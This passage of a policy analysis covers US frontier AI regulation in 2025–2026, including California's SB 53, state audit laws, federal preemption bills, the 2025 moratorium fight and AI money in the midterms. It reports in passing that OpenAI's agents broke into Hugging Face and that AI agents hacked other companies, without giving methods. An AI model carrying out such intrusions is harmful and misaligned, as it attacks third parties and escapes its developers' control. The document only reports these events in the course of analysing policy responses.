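Only California's law, SB 53, has a real record of compliance, and it had been in force for just over five months when Bullock examined it. Its most visible failure is xAI's thin safety framework. Other developers' frameworks are typically much more detailed, but several developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the law existed, so little credit for them belongs to the law.

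The Illinois audit would not fix the problem with xAI, because it mainly checks a company against its own framework. The Massachusetts text would address this weakness by requiring a risk report to give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. Outside evaluators would say publicly whether they agreed. California's plan for state baseline standards would also help, because a company could no longer choose how much to promise.

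SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has also turned out to be narrow. It covers loss of control over a model only when this causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was hurt, so that part did not apply. OpenAI might still have had to report the break-in under another part, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. In his September order, Newsom asked for a definition that would cover such incidents, which suggests his staff did not think the existing one clearly did.

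Even under good audit rules, auditors may not be frank. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. To address this, the November report suggested that state officials could assign evaluators to companies, but Illinois lets developers choose their own.

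### A base for stronger laws, or a limit on them

People who accept a weak first law, as Bullock does, usually expect to strengthen it later. Audits are their best example. Wiener removed them from SB 53 in 2025. Illinois enacted them in 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted for more demanding ones two months later, and California then began to license auditors. The shutdown power was lost when SB 1047 failed, and the 2025 expert report did not include it, but by November 2026 Newsom was asking for it himself.

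Other provisions have not returned. None of the three state laws makes developers liable for catastrophic harm as SB 1047 would have. New York's law still lacks its original fines, and SB 53 still lacks its earlier, lower revenue threshold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, so a judge will have to decide the question of liability under laws that legislators did not write for that purpose.

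Some evidence also supports the opposite fear, that a weak law becomes the most anyone will accept. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill than California's SB 53, and Hochul then brought it closer to the California law. In Massachusetts, OpenAI cited the Illinois law to argue against going further, but senators were using the same law as a starting point and had copied its audit language into their amendment. Both sides can cite a first law, so what happens next depends on which side has more support at the time.

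Safety advocates gained support in 2026 mostly because of AI incidents. Newsom's order cites AI agents that hacked other companies and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. OpenAI adopted its new position on shutdowns after the Hugging Face attack, and no advocate had offered it anything in return. California's existing law, SB 53, made the state's response easier because officials could amend it instead of designing a new law in an emergency. But the state might well have acted after those attacks even if SB 53 had never passed.

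The view that weak laws grow stronger also rests largely on proposals. Of the provisions that sponsors gave up, only annual audits have since become law as a duty on developers, and only in Illinois. If Massachusetts drops its evaluations in January and California's bill stalls, the evidence for this view will be one annual compliance audit and two statutes that regulate auditors. If both measures pass, two states will have gone well beyond SB 53 within about sixteen months of its signing.

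These additions came from several states, which matters for the argument over preemption. Illinois added audits while California had none, and Massachusetts proposed to go further while OpenAI was asking it not to. A federal ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reporting would block most of the Massachusetts amendment and much of California's November plan. State sponsors risked less by dropping a provision because another legislature, or their own a year later, could still pass it. Someone who makes the same concession in a federal bill with a ceiling gives up that second chance, and should ask for more in return than Wiener got for SB 53.

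## Whether time favours safety advocates

Anton Leicht urged safety advocates in October 2025 to make a deal soon because he expected their bargaining power to fall. He thought voters would care about jobs and children and that a rich super PAC would scare Congress away from frontier rules, and he did not count on the midterms or AI incidents to help them. Fourteen months later, advocates still have no federal law, but Congress has offered them much more than it did that autumn.

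### The federal offers, November 2025 to November 2026

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in November 2025, four months after the Senate rejected it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were "looking at" adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, noted that the moratorium's form was still unclear. During the summer, its supporters had offered to cut it from ten years to five and apply it only to states that wanted federal broadband grants. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the new attempt "a poison pill" and promised to block it. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, also thought it was controversial. Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported that House Republicans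 then backed away.

Leicht proposed accepting preemption in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers. The Republican leaders who wanted preemption had not offered any such duties, so no one in Congress was ready to make that deal when he proposed it.

Trump then acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" (quoted in Mintz's *2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook*, 2026). It created the Justice Department task force to sue states and told other agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states with unwelcome AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety. This was a concession to child-safety groups, but AI safety advocates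 got nothing. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, responded that "an executive order can't block states".

Much of the order then stalled. The task force started in January, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due within 90 days, was still outstanding in the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Lawsuits had more effect. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the act in May before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The White House had also helped defeat Utah's frontier safety bill in February. Advocates who refused a federal deal could therefore lose state protections anyway, without getting anything in return.

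Some Republicans tried to combine preemption with new protections. On 19 December Senator Blackburn published a summary of a bill that would write the executive order into law and protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The White House's four-page framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for national rules but preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator. It proposed no safety duties for frontier developers.

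In June, GAAIA was the first House offer in this series to combine preemption with binding duties on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act in July and Trahan's outline in November would each require the states to give up less, although the FRONTIER Act dropped GAAIA's sunset clause.

| Date | Proposal | New offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Moratorium in the defence bill | Nothing definite | House Republicans backed away |
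| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | A promise not to target child-safety laws | In force, but several steps stalled |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | National rules, with no frontier safety duties | Congress did not enact it |
| 4 June 2026 | GAAIA | Binding frontier duties, audits and a three-year limit on preemption | The sponsors rewrote it |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Preemption on three subjects and a power to suspend models | Sent to committee |
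| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's outline | Stronger state laws would survive | Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December |

The last row differs from the others because supporters of preemption did not make that offer. The July terms are still the best that both a Republican and a Democrat have publicly backed.

### Mythos and the Hugging Face attack

By early May, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the administration was considering a rule that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Less than two months earlier, the White House had asked Congress for light rules. Trump eventually ordered a system of voluntary reviews instead, and GAAIA appeared a few days later, Roll Call reported.

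Mythos does not fully explain GAAIA, because Mintz had already listed Obernolte in February among the Republicans drafting bills to limit state regulation or set a federal baseline. The model better explains why Obernolte found a Democratic partner, since Trahan wrote that it had motivated her to support the draft. Mythos also made the danger easier to describe to people who had never thought about it, because a senator can understand a program that finds security holes in a bank's software more easily than a forecast about superintelligence.

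OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, too late to shape much of the FRONTIER Act. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was still trying to add language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. The bill's preemption clause is narrower than GAAIA's because so many groups had objected to that one.

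The attack did produce a rush of other proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill to make developers keep a way of shutting their systems down.
- Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill on federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.
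- Ted Cruz, who had pushed for the moratorium in 2025, was working with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revive an AI safety bill.

In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Saxena reported. Johnson had said a few days earlier that AI legislation could not be rushed. Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". At the end of the month he had technology companies sign a voluntary agreement to police themselves, though he called it "morally binding".

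Leicht was too pessimistic about incidents. The Hugging Face attack helped change OpenAI's position on emergency shutdowns and led Newsom to ask for stronger rules in California. In Congress, it gave safety advocates more allies and bills, but Republican leaders still decided what came to a vote.

### What voters were worried about

Even before the summer's attack, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey reported by Hendrix in June. The figure was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Questions like this show that regulation is popular, but not how much voters care about it or which rules they want.

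The NBC exit poll in November came closer to measuring how much they cared. It found that 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Reports differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* applies those figures to data centres alone, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* applies them to "AI and data centers". Either way, the combined 56% includes people who mainly object to having a data centre near their home. Nazzaro and Frazin add that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

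Local votes were more one-sided. By one count, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, although trackers differ on the number. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. That does not prove the issue changed anyone's vote, because voters may also adopt the views of politicians they already like.

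This is good evidence for Leicht's central forecast that voters would worry about harms close to their own lives. Most of the reasons in the survey concern such harms, and very few people vote for or against a member of Congress because of audits.

But he underestimated how much general dislike of AI companies could help people with narrower aims. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A member of Congress therefore takes little risk by voting for a frontier safety bill, even if few constituents have heard of it, while opposing the bill at the industry's request has become riskier. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

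### Campaign money

Leicht expected the super PAC Leading the Future to frighten politicians away from frontier safety, and doubted that safety donors could protect enough of them. The group raised about $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Public First, a network that supports stricter regulation, outspent its rival, Leading the Future, reporting over $63 million in spending against at least $54 million. Public First Action, part of that network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred its donations to an associated nonprofit from being spent on elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million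 himself. The safety side was well funded partly because one AI developer and its executives disagreed with the other developers, so it depends on that developer.

Both networks are small compared with the personal spending of technology billionaires. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Those donors have many interests besides AI law, so counting all of that money as spending against regulation would be misleading.

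The main test of whether the industry could punish a politician was the Democratic House primary of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

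That result could have frightened other politicians, and it ended the congressional campaign of one of the movement's best-known legislators. But his side had nearly twice as much money from the AI networks as the other side, so the networks' spending alone does not explain his loss. The winners also lost support as a result of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

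The table lists the main races in which the networks or their allies spent money. The figures come from NDTV Profit, Miller and colleagues, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, House, New York | $15 million for him, $8 million against | Lost the primary |
| Scott Wiener, House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
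| Manny Rutinel, House, Colorado | Support from Public First | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, House, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million from Public First | Won the primary narrowly and kept her seat |
| Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked committee | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, House, Montana | Support from Leading the Future; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
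| Jimmy Gomez, House, California | Over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, House, Florida | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future | Won |

Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law, so Congress will have two members who have already negotiated with the industry. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, which rejected GAAIA. Guardrails Alliance is a newer super PAC, founded in June to oppose the industry's groups.

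The overall records are hard to compare because Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were expected to win anyway. Of its 48 candidates for Congress, 41 had won by NDTV Profit's count, with two races undecided. Public First won 10 of 17. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a report in WIRED. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

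Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections in the autumn. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI. Leading the Future says it favoured primaries because money works better there, as voters know less about the candidates. That could be true, since Public First made the same choice, but it does not explain why donors withdrew.

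Meta also took back some of its political money. It had committed $65 million to four super PACs for state elections, apparently because it was worried about a patchwork of state AI laws, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta took back $25 million, with $22 million refunded by one committee in July and August and $3 million by its California group in August. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. They came before the September debate about slowing AI development, so that debate cannot have caused them.

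The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Meta's California group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on the state's new AI safety rules. In May, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* listed Obernolte among the people Leading the Future was supporting. Within weeks he had published a bill that contained the preemption the super PAC wanted but also imposed frontier duties, including compulsory audits.

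Safety donors have also tried to win over Republicans. In July, Public First Action began a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Gaining Republican support matters more than winning another Democratic seat, because any bill in the next Congress will need Republican votes in the Senate. The first results were poor. UA.News reports that several Republicans supported by a Public First affiliate lost.

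Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028. It can achieve a great deal without winning elections, because a group that wants no law only has to stop a bill at one stage. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the midterms that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### What waiting has cost

Dean Ball's draft, the most detailed offer of October 2025, would have imposed two disclosure duties in exchange for three years of preemption on four subjects. By July 2026, the FRONTIER Act offered audits, incident reporting and a suspension power in exchange for preemption on three subjects. Judged by these terms, Leicht's forecast was wrong. Advocates gained bargaining power by waiting, although much of the gain came from events they did not cause and could not have predicted.

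However, better offers do not protect anyone until one of them becomes law. During those fourteen months, Anthropic built Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, with no federal safety statute in force. Leicht had also correctly warned that AI would be more capable by the time a new Congress met.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much delay could matter. Suppose only the years 2027 to 2030 count. A law like the July bill, passed now, adds 1 unit of safety a year to what the states provide, or 4 in total. A stronger law with a floor adds 2 units a year, but Trump vetoes it, so it cannot take effect until the start of 2029. It then adds 4 units over the remaining two years. Waiting therefore breaks even only if the stronger law is certain to pass in 2029. If the chance is 50%, waiting has an expected value of 2 units, and passing the weaker law now is better.

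If the stronger law could take effect at the start of 2028, it would be worth 6, and waiting would be better if the chance of getting it were above two-thirds. So the result depends mostly on the president and less on how popular regulation becomes. It also depends on when the danger comes, because a strong law that arrives late loses less of its value if the risk is much greater in 2029 and 2030 than in earlier years.

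The example is unfair in one way to those who refused, because acceptance alone could not have made the July bill law. Republican leaders never brought it to the House floor, even though several safety groups had publicly praised it. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package. If House leaders were not going to allow a vote, safety advocates did not lose a law by holding out.

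Safety advocates also lose less by waiting when the states are active. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats a majority of governorships, 30 in all, and full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These wins improve the safety advocates' fallback, because more states could now pass frontier AI laws or sue developers. The federal task force can still challenge any laws the states pass.

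### The lame-duck session

Republicans control both chambers until early January, so they decide what Congress votes on in December. Restrictions on chip exports have the best chance. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, faces a scandal over its chief executive and sales to China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Senate has also voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits and the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

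Congress is unlikely to pass a frontier safety law this month. Trahan is still rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Republicans could try to attach a ceiling version to the defence bill, but Senate Democrats could block it, as they threatened to do in 2025. They have much more reason to block it now because they will control the Senate in a month.

Developers have the opposite incentive. If they want a ceiling, their chances are better in December than they will be for at least two years, so they should be most willing to make concessions then. For example, they could offer to support Anthropic's audit proposals or the suspension power in the July bill. No such offer had become public by 1 December.

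### The new Congress

The first results in January will probably be investigations. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings, demands for documents and testimony from executives early in 2027. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about misalignment and other safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies face no penalty for ignoring that request, but from January these leaders will be able to issue subpoenas. Congress could therefore learn a good deal about what happens inside the companies without passing a law.

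Safety legislation will compete with other subjects for Congress's attention. Crowell & Moring list data centres first among the new majority's priorities, and the National Law Review article gives children's online safety and chip controls the best odds of becoming law. Democrats also want to tax data centres and AI. They disagree about how to regulate developers, and their proposals range from federal technical standards to a charter like the ones banks need. Jeffries has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. This fits Leicht's warning that politicians would respond to public anger with bills about something else.

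But frontier safety is much higher on the agenda than he expected. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles for a law, including enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. The National Law Review article predicts that frontier safety bills will gain "real momentum". More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Moran, the Republican sponsor of the shutdown bill, is one of its chairs.

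Trahan sits on the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, and the new House could pass her proposed federal floor without any Republican votes. A Senate filibuster or Trump's veto could still stop the bill. Even then, a House vote would be useful as a starting position for 2029, though it would not bind any developer.

The election has made preemption by Congress much less likely, which protects state laws but also weakens the incentive for a deal. Developers can no longer expect a federal limit on state rules in exchange for their support, and the president can block a federal minimum that states could exceed. Federal duties on frontier developers would have to attract Republican votes for some reason other than preemption, such as fear of another cyberattack or a desire for predictable rules after the Fable 5 order.

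Supporters could also attach those duties to a bill that Trump wants to sign. The usual candidates are the defence bill and the annual spending bills. House Republicans considered attaching the moratorium to the defence bill in 2025, and Democrats will control both chambers when Congress takes up the next defence bill in 2027.

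## Whether the coalition survives a deal

Any federal law on frontier AI will need votes from members of Congress who care more about children, jobs or states' rights than about catastrophic risk. Many of those members, and the groups that lobby them, helped stop preemption in 2025. They might not help pass a safety law, because agreeing on what a law should contain is harder than agreeing to block one.

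Broad preemption threatens everyone in the coalition against it. Child-safety groups could lose state laws on chatbots, unions could lose state rules on AI at work, and safety advocates could lose laws such as California's SB 53. State officials would lose the power to write some of these laws. They can all oppose the same clause without agreeing on what Congress should do instead, but to pass a law they would have to support one text, and each wants Congress to act on a different subject.

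Procedure also makes bills easier to block, because a bill can fail in one chamber however popular it is in the other. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require online platforms to take reasonable measures to protect users under 17 from harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026).

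### The moratorium fight of 2025

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the Republican budget bill. Zweifel-Keegan's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* reported that the committee published the text shortly before a session scheduled for 13 May. The House passed the bill later that month. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was surprised to learn afterwards that the bill contained the moratorium. She said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it.

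The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it.

Senate rules require the provisions of a budget bill to concern federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. His first version would have cut off states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, Insurance Journal reported. In late June he narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted a narrower version on Friday 27 June, according to News From The States. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the new money.

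Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four of the 53 Republican senators to join them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was planning an amendment to remove it, so Cruz had a strong reason to negotiate with her.

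Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise on Sunday 29 June, and Blackburn dropped her planned amendment, according to Axios (2025). The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and would exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, unfair or deceptive practices, and the use of a person's name, image or likeness. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* supported the deal.

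But states would have had to prove that even these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios (2025) reported. Almost any child-safety law for chatbots places some burden on AI companies, because they have to build and test safeguards. A company could therefore argue in court that the burden was disproportionate.

Opponents attacked this wording within a day, and the Senate Commerce Committee collected their statements in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the moratorium could still apply to Tennessee's own ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, complained that the senators' text was "developed without our input and released late last night". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen (2025) called the exemptions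 "meaningless". Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey warned that companies would challenge nearly every state law on consumer protection, children's safety or privacy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

Blackburn withdrew on Monday night. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but rejected the wording, the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart* reported. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, with support from Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on Tuesday 1 July.

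The 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, the moratorium was likely to fail, and its supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it. Some of the 99 would probably have accepted the five-year version two days earlier.

### What one senator could concede

Blackburn could drop her own amendment, but she could not stop Common Sense Media or Public Citizen from lobbying other senators. Cruz had made concessions and still faced most of the same opposition. A company that made a private deal with one safety group would have the same problem, which is a weakness in Leicht's plan for quiet talks.

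Blackburn had won exemptions for subjects she had worked on for years, but none for frontier safety. The draft would still have barred state laws on AI models and automated decisions, according to News From The States. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 were not yet law, and under the compromise each state would probably have had to choose between enacting its bill and receiving a share of the $500 million. Blackburn had never claimed to represent safety advocates, so she was not betraying them.

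A better deal might have lasted longer. The burden test canceled much of what the exemptions protected, and Common Sense Media had no part in writing the exemptions. If Cruz had removed the test and consulted the groups first, he might have divided them. Common Sense Media's statement was about state laws that protect children, whereas Public Citizen objected to Congress undoing state protections in general and would have been harder to satisfy.

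The failure did some damage at first. Two days after the vote, Axios (2025) reported that "bridges were burned" and that KOSA had become harder to pass. But in August 2026 Cruz's own committee approved KOSA unanimously, and by then it had 75 Senate co-sponsors. Blackburn could recover because her colleagues still needed her vote, but a safety group that upset its allies with an unpopular concession would have no vote to offer them.

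### Trading preemption for child safety

By June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating over preemption again, this time with the White House. The administration wanted Congress to override some state AI laws and would support online-safety bills in return, as Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 8 June. Her spokesperson listed three items:

- the Senate version of KOSA;
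- the NO FAKES Act, which would ban digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness made without permission;
- age verification requirements.

Reports differed on how much state law the package would override. According to James Madison Institute's *Center for Technology and Innovation*, Blackburn's office described "subject-matter" preemption, which would stop states from regulating the topics in the package but no others. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* described a three-year block on state AI regulation. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was divided on the question.

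None of the three items in the deal dealt with catastrophic risk. Subject-matter preemption would therefore have left state frontier safety laws in place, but under a general block, safety advocates could have lost those laws and received nothing in return.

Some child-safety groups took part this time. According to the James Madison Institute, they asked the White House at a meeting on the package to add Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors. That suggests they were at least willing to discuss terms. But Axios reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws.

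Other opponents of preemption disliked what the White House was offering in return. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* quotes a statement by Fight for the Future, an internet-rights group, that much of civil society opposed KOSA while Microsoft, Apple and Meta supported it. Under the trade, these groups would have lost state laws they wanted in exchange for a federal law they did not want.

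Blackburn also had personal reasons to want a deal. According to IAPP, she was running for the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee against another member of Congress, and Trump had endorsed neither of them. IAPP also reported that Trump met her and Cruz on 20 July but did not give the package a final endorsement.

The two chambers also disagreed about child safety itself. That summer the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act. Its version of KOSA lacked the Senate's "duty of care", a requirement to take reasonable steps against harms caused by features such as endless scrolling. Blackburn said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version.

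KOSA and the NO FAKES Act then moved through Senate committees as separate bills. By mid-September both were awaiting a full Senate vote, according to Blackburn's *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026). Child-safety advocates had got that far without a deal on preemption.

Frontier safety entered the Senate's bargaining after the Hugging Face attack. A draft described in September would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Within about three months, senators had considered preemption as part of both a child-safety deal and a frontier safety deal. The two deals need not compete if each overrides only state laws on its own subject. But if Congress had preempted state AI laws in general in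 exchange for KOSA, safety advocates would have had little left to offer the companies.

### Who rejected GAAIA

GAAIA is better evidence than the moratorium about which partners safety advocates might lose, because it offered them substantial federal duties in exchange for preemption. Unions, consumer groups and the House Democrats' AI commission rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported. Ted Lieu and Sam Liccardo, two Democrats who worked closely on AI, had balked at its preemption terms before it came out, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that recent proposals had divided Democrats between compromise and sweeping regulation.

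State officials have opposed several forms of preemption, but the attorneys general do not appear to have sent a joint letter on GAAIA.

| Officials | What they opposed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators from all 50 states | The moratorium | Before the vote of 1 July 2025 |
| 40 attorneys general | The moratorium | Before the vote of 1 July 2025 |
| 17 Republican governors | The moratorium | 27 June 2025 |
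| Attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia | Preemption by the Federal Communications Commission | By early June 2026 |
| 203 state lawmakers from 42 states | GAAIA's three-year freeze | 16 June 2026 |

The date of the governors' letter comes from a House Judiciary Committee hearing record, and the date of the lawmakers' letter from Broadband Breakfast. The lawmakers were a small minority of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, but they came from most states and included Republicans such as Utah's Doug Fiefia.

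Some critics of GAAIA's terms later worked with its sponsors. Saxena reported that by September Liccardo was saying "We need to get Jay's legislation done", meaning Jay Obernolte's. That month Lieu and Valerie Foushee, both co-chairs of the commission that had rejected GAAIA, signed a letter with Obernolte and Trahan. The ten signatories, from both parties, asked House leaders to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills, so signing did not commit anyone to preemption.

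The AFL-CIO would be harder to win back, because it opposes any preemption and the FRONTIER Act would still take some power from the states. A union has little reason to campaign against a bill that leaves workplace laws alone, but it might fear that a narrow preemption clause would set a precedent for a broader one.

### Republican opponents

Opponents of preemption range from Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, to the left wing of the House. In November 2025 more than a simple majority of the Congressional Progressive Caucus voted to oppose adding preemption to the annual defence bill. The caucus (2025) cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, dangerous chatbots and teenage suicides. Republican opponents more often defend their states' authority, though many also worry about harm to children. Few opponents in either party are motivated mainly by catastrophic risk.

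Fiefia's career suggests that a Republican can disagree with the White House on AI and survive politically. In June 2026, four months after the administration opposed his frontier safety bill, he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported. AI may have had little to do with the result.

One conservative leader called Blackburn's package the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of "the populist AI revolt", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*. The same person had reservations about the preemption the deal might include.

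On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks from AI, while states keep their power to protect consumers, workers and children (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Two Democrats, Wes Moore and Josh Stein, and two Republicans, Mike Braun and Spencer Cox, led work on the proposal. The governors will judge any preemption bill by the association's existing principles on federalism, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

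That division resembles the FRONTIER Act's and the one Fiefia favours. State officials may therefore be most willing to give up the frontier safety laws, which safety advocates value most. That would make a narrow deal easier to pass, but safety advocates could not count on governors to defend SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the governors have not endorsed any bill, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah.

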